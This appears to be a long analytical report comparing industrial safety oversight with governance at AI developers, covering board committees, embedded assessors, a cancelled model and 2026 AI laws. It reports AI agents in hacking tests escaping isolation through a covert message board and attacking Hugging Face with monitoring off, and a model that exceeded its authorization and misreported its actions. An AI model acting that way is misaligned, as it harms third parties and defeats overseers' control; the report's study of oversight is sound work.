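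The rarer disasters are, the harder it is to tell from a company's record whether a reform reduced the risk. If a company has one disaster every 20 years on average, a decade without one is less than 1.3 times as likely if the reform halved the risk as it is if the risk stayed the same.

A new disaster is also only weak evidence that reforms failed. The company in the first example would have an 86 percent chance of at least one disaster in ten years if nothing had improved, and a 63 percent chance if the risk had halved. A disaster is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely without the improvement. The investigation afterward is usually more informative, because investigators can find out whether the company knew about the hazard and what its new safety body did about it.

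### Better measures

Counting more frequent events, such as leaks, can show sooner whether a reform is working. If a company has 100 serious leaks a year, chance alone will typically move the count by about ten, so a fall to 50 would be noticeable within a year. This method works only if leaks and explosions have common causes, and if the company keeps counting leaks in the same way and adjusts for plants it has bought or sold.

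In *Why 'safety cultures' don't work*, the Australian National University sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues that oil and gas companies should identify and eliminate the obvious precursors to a catastrophe. On a drilling rig, these would include kicks, which BP's Gulf safety report did not count before the Macondo blowout.

Companies can also test their safeguards directly. Useful measures include the share of relief valves that open at the right pressure, how many days broken detectors go unrepaired, and how often auditors find problems that managers had reported as fixed. Someone outside the plant's management should choose what to check, preferably at random, and compare the equipment with the records. Such a check would have been a good test of the claim that workers at Davis-Besse had cleaned the reactor head.

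A company with many sites could learn more about a reform's effects by introducing it first at some sites, chosen at random, and comparing them with the sites that don't yet have it. Nearly every case in this history lacks such a comparison.

### Why reforms fade

The best-known explanation comes from *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. The paper describes workers and managers as moving within a space that has three boundaries: bankruptcy, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier methods to avoid overwork. Both pressures move the organization toward unsafe operation.

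People often cannot see how close they are to an accident, because hazardous plants have several layers of protection. If one fails, nothing happens, so nobody notices that the plant now depends on the others. Rasmussen's example is a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Decisions about equipment, passenger numbers, schedules and docking had each seemed reasonable to the people making them, but together they left the ship in danger.

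According to this theory, a safety campaign works only while someone sustains it. An added safety margin may not last either, since people tend to use it up, as drivers may do when they get better brakes. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practice working near it.

The theory fits BP's cost-cutting and Davis-Besse's growing tolerance of acid. But investigators can find cost pressure before almost any accident, and many companies under the same pressure never have one. A computer simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift Rasmussen described, which shows that the theory is coherent but not that it is true of real companies.

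Staff turnover may have a similar effect even without pressure to save money. If 10 percent of employees leave each year, regardless of how long they have worked there, only about 35 percent of those who lived through an accident will remain after ten years. Their replacements learn the rule without having seen why it matters. This explanation is plausible for Texas City, where managers changed often, and for Boeing, where many workers were new, but there is little direct evidence for it. Well-informed people can also become complacent, as some did at Davis-Besse.

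Reporting a safety measure to directors also gives managers a reason to improve that measure, and they then spend less time on other hazards. BP did this with injury rates before 2005, and the habit is still common. In *What Directors Get Wrong About Workplace Safety*, Martin (2026) complains that safety programs still focus too much on lagging measures. Replacing a bad indicator helps for a while, but the new one can distort behavior too. Reform programs are especially vulnerable to this problem because completed recommendations are easy to count.

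These explanations suggest different remedies. A permanent counterweight, such as a regulator or a safety department with its own budget, addresses cost pressure. Physical changes protect better against forgetting, because a redesigned door plug works even if the mechanic has never heard of the accident. Random checks of items not on the usual list make it harder for a company to improve its safety metrics without improving safety.

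### How far to centralize safety

Hopkins (2019) thinks companies spend too much effort on changing attitudes. His book *Organising for Safety* argues that a company's structure creates its culture, and that decentralized companies let production and profit take precedence over safety. An engineer who answers to a plant manager will find it hard to insist on an expensive repair. Hopkins wants specialists to answer to more senior specialists, in a chain that reaches the top of the company.

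Monteiro and colleagues, including Hopkins, studied an unnamed oil and gas company in 2016 and 2017. Two of its facilities, in different business units, each lost the spare pump in a safety system. One assessed the risk and paid for a temporary backup. The other decided, without involving headquarters specialists, that nothing had really changed. It ran for almost two months without the spare or any extra precautions, and the regulator shut it down. Staff also sometimes asked one company expert after another until they got the advice they wanted.

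The company had recently centralized human resources, so local personnel managers answered to headquarters, but local safety managers still answered to the head of their own business unit. This suggests that the company knew how to create an independent reporting line but had not done so for safety.

This case shows how decentralization can go wrong, but it can't establish how often that happens, because the researchers chose the company for its highly decentralized safety function and had no centralized company to compare it with. They also acknowledge that central decisions can be slow, and that people with two bosses may be unsure whom to obey. They propose stationing specialists at each site but having them report to the central department, much as BP did after Deepwater Horizon.

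The main objection to a powerful safety department is that it can make safety seem like somebody else's job. Operators know their equipment best and are the first to see it fail. Rasmussen expected that regulation based on results rather than detailed rules would make "the traditional, separate safety organisation obsolete", because safety would become part of every manager's normal decisions. According to slides from MIT, separate safety groups may produce a lot of paperwork that has little effect on design or operations.

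Some statistical evidence supports this view. Lauver and Trank (2012), in *Safety and Organizational Design Factors*, surveyed managers at US organizations and obtained complete data from 48. Organizations that spread responsibility for safety more widely tended to have fewer injuries, weighted by seriousness. The correlation was −0.37, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −0.60 to −0.15, so differences in decentralization would account for about 14 percent of the variation in injuries. But the organizations had volunteered, and a company with a strong central department could also answer yes to one of the survey's questions, which was whether everyone there saw safety as their concern.

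Both sides cite Deepwater Horizon. Hopkins blames BP's loose collection of regional businesses, in which engineers answered to line managers. Lauver and Trank point to a reorganization shortly before the blowout that moved wells from project teams to functional departments and left people confused about who was responsible. Both accounts could be right, since a company can be too decentralized overall and still leave it unclear who is responsible for a particular well.

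The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on research about different decisions. Operators are well placed to prevent everyday injuries and notice strange readings, but poorly placed to decide whether their own plant may skip an expensive safeguard, because they bear its cost and rarely see the disaster it is meant to prevent. It therefore makes sense to leave daily safety to line managers but require a central specialist to approve exceptions to safety standards.

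### The reforms compared

The table applies the four questions for judging an oversight body to one important body at each company or group of companies.

| Body | What does it cover? | What information reaches it? | What can it stop or change? | Who can weaken or end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP's central safety department after 2010 | Operations across the company | Its own audits and specialists on site | Can halt work | Chief executive, once legal agreements expired |
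| Boeing's board safety committee | Design to maintenance, but not production rates specifically | Mostly management's reports | Can question executives and hire experts | The board, within the terms of a court settlement |
| US nuclear safety review boards | One utility's plants | Mostly documents prepared by plant staff | Can only advise | The utility, often needing NRC approval |
| TEPCO's monitoring committee | Nuclear reform, with little attention to security before 2021 | Mostly TEPCO's presentations | Can advise and criticize publicly | TEPCO |

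No body in the table combines the power to halt work with lasting protection from the company it oversees.

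## Who oversees safety at AI developers now

AI models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and could escape their developers' control. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a committee of directors that can stop it from releasing a model. Boeing's safety committee has no comparable power over production. Anthropic, which makes Claude, relies on a trust that chooses directors and on an executive responsible for its safety policy. Google DeepMind and Meta leave most decisions to managers.

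### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of the company that builds OpenAI's models. The foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee. In 2024 OpenAI announced that executives would brief the committee on safety tests of major models, and that the committee would have the authority to delay a release.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. When OpenAI announced his appointment in September 2024, the other members were the chief executive of the website Quora, a retired US Army general and a former general counsel of Sony. In September 2026 the committee gained a second AI specialist, Paul Christiano, who had helped develop a standard method of training chatbots while working at OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the chance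 of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable.

The committee's current powers come partly from a bargain with two states. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that OpenAI made in return. Five of them bear directly on safety oversight:

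- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee may require the company to reduce a risk, and may halt a release.
- The committee's chair must stay off the company's board but can observe its meetings.
- Within a year, at least one other foundation director must also serve only on the foundation's board.
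- The company must give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs.

When the coalition wrote its report, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Christiano's statement mentions only the nonprofit board, so his appointment may satisfy the fourth condition.

In May 2026 Kolter testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the committee is more than a formality, but it comes from the committee's own chair, and OpenAI has not explained when or why the delays happened.

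OpenAI's managers make most of the decisions before a model reaches the committee. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of managers recommends safeguards, senior executives accept or reject them, and the committee oversees those decisions. Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the committee has the final say on releases. Both descriptions could be accurate if the committee can reverse the executives' decisions, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's approval right.

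The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them check on the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a grantmaking organization. He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to describe the committee's role.

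### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They stole the company's internal credentials and copied some of its private code. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but agents had been communicating through an improvised message board since May.

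OpenAI had several chances to notice the attack. On June 27 its staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. The software OpenAI uses to monitor models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI realized a week late that its models were behind the attack, after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly.

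OpenAI says the committee will oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. The committee's power to halt a release would not have prevented this attack, because the damage happened during testing. The committee can also demand other precautions, but only if it learns of a problem in time.

### Anthropic's trust and its safety officer

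Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of people with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees would gradually gain the power to choose a majority of the company's directors. That power lets them change who supervises the chief executive, but it is a slow way to influence a decision about a particular model. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

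Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities in its models. Under the version adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. They must share their decision and the evidence with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but they do not need the trust's approval. Employees can report violations of the policy to the officer anonymously.

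Jared Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, became the company's Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. He had the seniority and technical knowledge to challenge colleagues, but he does not provide an independent reporting line, since he helps lead the company's research and shares responsibility for the models he is supposed to judge. Anthropic has since revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. There is little public evidence of how its Long-Term Benefit Trust has influenced safety decisions.

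### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), plans for handling dangerous capabilities go to internal councils, including one devoted to the safety of highly advanced AI. The councils can include people from outside a product team, but their members are company staff. Google's parent, Alphabet, had no board committee dedicated to AI safety in 2025.

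Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), research and product teams assess the risks and senior leaders decide whether to release a model. Meta does not appear to have a board committee like OpenAI's. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of shareholders' votes, so even a strong committee would depend on his support. In its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), Elon Musk's xAI planned to make particular employees responsible for particular risks. xAI also appears to have had no such board committee.

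Google and Meta have accepted some outside review. In February and March 2026, they joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR reported that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

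### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded assessors, outside evaluators with access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic reasoned that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help criminals or competitors, but that it could let outsiders see the information and report their conclusions. On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun this work. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, on more limited terms.

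Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information but cannot veto METR's conclusions.

METR's first report under the arrangement examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the question, holding about 15 interviews and studying internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though a figure of 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice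 as Fast* (2026).

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed the redactions at the top and described the missing evidence in general terms. Readers could see that METR had based its estimate on evidence they could not check, but they had to trust METR's reading of it. METR thought much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

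*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had argued in September that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. The comparison with banking is also generous to Anthropic, because a bank cannot make its government supervisors leave. However, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, and it publicized redactions that were awkward for Anthropic.

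### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced pilots with METR and three other organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors control their own reports, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These terms are less restrictive than those in the contract excerpts OpenAI published in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which required outside testers to get its written approval before publishing.

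| Assessor | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | Its conclusions, minus non-public information that Anthropic redacts |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Two reports; OpenAI may not request redactions just because a finding is unfavorable |
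| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in one very large training run, and the systems for monitoring models | Its findings, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Findings about released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

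The nonprofit Transluce has published the clearest account of its terms, which cover a pilot assessment with OpenAI. Its staff will have six weeks of access from early December to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is not comparable to an employee's.

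Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, a serious limitation after an incident that began with models still in training. But it will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, and can take disputes to the committee directly. The committee will then have information that does not pass through OpenAI's managers. Boeing's safety committee relied mostly on managers' reports before the door plug accident.

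Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer assignment, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo can tell the public how OpenAI's conditions limited its work. It cannot publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule guards against rumors, but it makes a frank employee's account less useful to an assessor when no document supports it.

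In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's September promise of employee-level access. OpenAI says the pilots meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Both claims could be true, because Altman's promise went further than that pledge.

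No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to have embedded assessors, so either company can let these arrangements lapse. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such work may achieve little if evaluators get too little access or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

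### The release that OpenAI canceled

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to use the model in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model did only what it was authorized to do, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done.

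Canceling a finished product because of safety tests is costly, and it is stronger evidence of good conduct than a written policy. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for canceling the model but objects that a private company should not have sole responsibility for such a decision. If OpenAI's executives had judged the same results differently, the company could have released the model unless the board committee had stepped in.

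OpenAI does not appear to have said whether the committee demanded the cancellation, approved it or was only told about it. If managers made the decision themselves, that reflects well on them but does not show whether the committee would have stopped them from going ahead.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

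Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing OpenAI's investigation and the messages in question. Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers could have broken a confidentiality rule while trying to tell an evaluator something important, and OpenAI could have punished them only for that breach and still frightened other employees. AI companies have good reasons to protect their secrets, but outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look.

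It is not publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the dismissals. A review by directors who did not run the investigation could have reassured employees somewhat.

### What the law requires in December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to explain how their internal governance will put it into practice. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and requires an anonymous internal channel for those reports. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

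OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the California and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. For example, the older framework commits OpenAI to stop development if a model reaches certain critical capabilities, but the newer one does not. OpenAI describes the newer document as a legal baseline and says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework where its practices go further. But California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the framework it files under the law, so stricter promises made only in the Preparedness Framework may be harder to enforce.

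New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's usual 15 days.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, ranging from two to 15 days, and asks companies to assign responsibility for risk at every level, including the board. OpenAI gives this role to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. Meta declined to sign the code but must still obey the act.

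None of these laws requires a board committee that can halt a release. OpenAI has agreed with California and Delaware to keep one, but those agreements do not bind its competitors.

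## Which lessons carry over to AI developers

By 2020, researchers were already citing Boeing as a warning for AI companies. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) noted that in fiscal year 2014 the FAA oversaw only 4 percent of the people doing certification work on its behalf. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) drew on aerospace checklists and design records to develop a method for companies to audit their own AI systems. Later proposals borrow more from these industries, including the use of investigators and resident examiners.

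### What the proposals borrow

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with Boeing, Three Mile Island and NASA before the 1986 Challenger disaster. Normalization of deviance means coming to accept breaches of safety norms because nothing bad has happened yet. The paper identifies four causes and finds all of them in AI development: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, information that gets stuck inside an organization, and outside oversight that weakens over time.

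The comparison is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Barkett and colleagues chose disasters that investigators had documented thoroughly, so their cases cannot show how often companies with the same four problems avoid a disaster. They also accept that an AI company that revises its safety policy may be learning rather than drifting, and they suggest checking whether revisions tend to follow new safety findings or rivals' moves.

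Other proposals concentrate on inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside auditors to examine a whole company, including its security and how it makes safety decisions. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group ARI, would instead use federal examiners, modeled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervisors at the largest banks. The plan would apply to companies that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations.

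The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face prompted calls for an AI version of the NTSB. Arnold and Llerena, quoted in Common Dreams, objected that outsiders had apparently examined the incident only "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony.

Proposals differ on how much power such a body should have. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a government agency both investigate incidents and order companies to fix their safeguards. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues for separating operators, regulators and investigators, because otherwise companies may suppress reports or regulators may politicize them. Boeing's door plug accident supports separation, since the NTSB was free to name the FAA's poor oversight as a contributing factor.

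Peer review like INPO's would be harder to copy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls nuclear power an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but notes that INPO has the backing of a mutual insurer and a regulator that can revoke licenses. AI companies would also have to open their research to direct competitors. Even some new reactor companies have not committed to joining INPO, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

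*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) objects more broadly to copying other industries, arguing that a company cannot install a safety culture like software. TEPCO's experience supports this, but structure still matters because an employee who is willing to speak up must be able to reach someone with the power to act.

### Covering internal use of unreleased models

BP's outside panel examined refineries, but the company's next disaster happened on a drilling rig. An AI company could make a similar mistake by reviewing only the models it sells. The lesson applies to AI because a model can do serious harm before its release, as shown by the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

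*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies disclose what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) goes further and proposes a board, possibly of outside experts, that would make the final decisions on internal use.

The main difficulty is that researchers run experiments constantly. A board that had to approve each one would either delay the work or sign without reading. Nuclear plants ask the NRC's permission only for changes that fail preset criteria. An AI company could send its board only the riskiest cases, such as a model more capable than any before it or one that can change the company's own code. But someone would have to classify the experiments correctly. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated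 from one another, so its staff might well have classified those tests as low risk.

### Giving directors a second source of information

Boeing's directors seem to have learned of the problem with removing parts only through a line about regulatory notices. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) recommends a team of auditors who report to the board and are independent of senior management. Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors give directors their full reports, even if the public sees a redacted version.

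This helps only if someone in the company has noticed the danger and the directors can understand it. OpenAI had a warning to pass on, because a monitoring tool had raised the alert in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But part-time directors may not have understood it better than the on-call staff did. TEPCO's auditors, none of whom had worked in security, saw the slow detector repairs but did not record them as a failing.

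The auditors therefore need technical skill, which is scarce outside the companies. Tech Policy Press argues that real enforcement is impossible if the only people able to audit AI systems work for the companies being regulated. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. That would reduce conflicts of interest but also shrink the small pool of available experts.

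### Giving reviewers the power to delay

After Deepwater Horizon, BP's central safety department could keep a rig from starting work. A similar power would be easy to define at an AI company, because a model's release is also a single decision with a date. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to be able to delay a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship. They also want the company to have to produce evidence of safety before each wider stage of a release. Before the Challenger launch, the burden of proof was the reverse, and engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe in order to stop it.

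A delay is useful only if the company can use the time, for example to run more tests or repair a safeguard. Critics can also object that a careful company that waits may lose customers to a careless one, leaving the public no safer. This objection is serious for long delays by one company, but weaker for a delay of a few weeks or a rule that binds everyone. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all favor outside testing before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

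ARI would let senior federal officials halt a company's development, internal use or release of a model in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. That limit would protect companies from arbitrary orders but give the government only three days to prepare its case.

Lower-ranking employees also need some power to stop work. Corporate Board Member's *What Boards Should Learn From Deepwater Horizon* compares stop-work authority with a factory worker's right to halt production over a defect. That authority does not help if the people who have it think nothing is wrong, as happened at Macondo.

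### Protecting monitors from dismissal

In the study by Gallo and colleagues, companies committed fewer violations while they had a monitor, but violations returned to their earlier level afterward. AI companies can let their arrangements with embedded assessors lapse, whereas PG&E cannot dissolve the public safety committee at Diablo Canyon.

Under ARI's plan, government staff would do all the examinations at first, and private organizations would take on some of them in stages. If enough qualified private organizations emerged, each company would choose one for each type of risk to work alongside the government's examiners. Eventually the company would choose one private organization and the government would assign another, and government staff would still do some of the examinations. Brundage and colleagues would add a nonprofit body to check the auditors, and standard contract terms to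 stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors.

Having the government appoint examiners works only if it can choose competent people and leave them alone, which it may not be able to do. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists in agreements with Boeing, and a future administration could assign examiners for political reasons. Employees may also be less frank with government examiners, since INPO's supporters say that confidentiality makes plant staff more open. Splitting the appointments between company and government seems a sensible compromise, but ARI concedes that a strong market of private examiners may never develop.

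### Reporting the state of safeguards

BP's falling injury rates revealed nothing about its relief valves. An AI company that reports only incidents could be similarly misled, because it might have no serious ones for years. Its directors could instead ask for measures such as these:

- the share of internal test runs on which monitoring software is switched on
- the number of days that known security weaknesses remain unrepaired
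- the share of deliberately planted misbehavior that the monitoring software catches, much as Boeing hid objects in aircraft to test its inspectors

The first measure could have exposed the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face attack if the count had included those tests.

These measures assume that the company knows which safeguards matter. Engineers know what a relief valve is for, but researchers are less sure what would stop a highly capable model from causing harm, so a company could improve its figures for years without becoming much safer. Fixing a security weakness is still worthwhile under almost any theory of the danger. Sharing findings would help companies identify better measures. Airlines pool their data to find what precedes accidents, while AI companies seem to be working on safety individually, Gizmodo reported.

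Grading companies' written policies helps to find gaps, but it is a poor substitute for checking whether anyone follows them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 90 percent for having a risk committee of managers and 75 percent for its rules on when to proceed, but zero for naming who was responsible for each risk.

### How AI differs from the older industries

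There is no agreed way to measure whether an AI model is safe. Critical aircraft systems have a standard limit of one failure per billion hours of use, according to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, and nuclear engineers estimate how often a reactor core might be damaged. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of the field, describes proposals to make AI developers show that their risks are below set thresholds, but developers would need a way to measure those risks. Without one, a body that only checks compliance would have little to check against, which strengthens the case for expert reviewers who can weigh ambiguous evidence. However, an impatient chief executive would also find it easier to dispute the reviewers' conclusions.

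The United States also has no AI regulator with licensing powers like the NRC's. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of up to 30 days and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). In practice the government has gone further. ARI says the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The White House finalized its testing framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

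AI companies lack a predictable regulator, which weakens the case for internal review bodies that can only advise. A nuclear review board can be advisory because the NRC can shut down the plant. An AI company's own reviewers have less regulatory backing, so they have a greater need for the power to halt work themselves.

AI products change within months, and sometimes much faster. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, and want those conclusions to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. This is a reason to prefer permanent staff who can review a major change when it happens over a committee that meets twice a year.

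AI has little accident history, so it is hard to know which warning signs deserve attention or whether an oversight body is working. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that public databases of AI incidents cover many unrelated industries and lack aviation's specialist investigators. One entry, about patrol robots that warded off homeless people, is little help in judging whether an agent might escape a test. This shortage of evidence is a reason to investigate near misses thoroughly and to be cautious about copying any particular committee, since nobody can yet show that it prevents AI accidents.

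### A release decision before a nuclear-style review board

Suppose a company plans to release an AI agent that writes and runs software for its customers. Its review board follows the minimum requirements common at nuclear plants. The board has five members, at most two of whom helped build the agent, and it can only advise.

Two weeks before the launch, the board receives the safety test results, a list of changes since the previous model and a log of problems that arose when employees used the agent. It also receives a report on the state of the safeguards and any written objections from staff. Barkett and colleagues want companies to answer such objections in writing.

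The main result is that the agent never exceeded its permissions in 2,000 test tasks. One member asks what violation rate this rules out. An agent that broke its limits once in every 670 tasks, on average, would have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 2,000. If customers gave it a million tasks a day, it would commit about 1,500 violations daily. The test therefore cannot show that violations will be rare in absolute terms, even if the test tasks resemble real ones.

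Another member asks how many other tests the staff ran and why they left those results out, a question that might have exposed the manipulated earthquake data at Chubu Electric. The members also read a random sample of the agent's complete records, because a summary might omit the strangest behavior. They ask who could withdraw the agent after release, and how quickly.

The board recommends giving the agent to 1,000 customers first and expanding only if the evidence from their use is good. Under the nuclear terms, the chief executive could reject this advice and launch anyway. Stronger terms would require sending the disagreement to the directors' safety committee within 24 hours and postponing the launch until the committee had decided.

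Even the stronger board would have serious weaknesses. Employees might already have used the agent for weeks, which would be too late for the board to prevent an accident inside the company. The product team would have written most of what the board read. The agent might also behave differently in tests than in use, a problem that does not arise with a relief valve.

The board could also lose track of the agent after its release. If the company changed the agent every few weeks and classified each change as minor, the board might not read about any of them until its next meeting. Permanent staff with the right to hold back any update would help, but they would have to recognize a dangerous change among many that looked routine.
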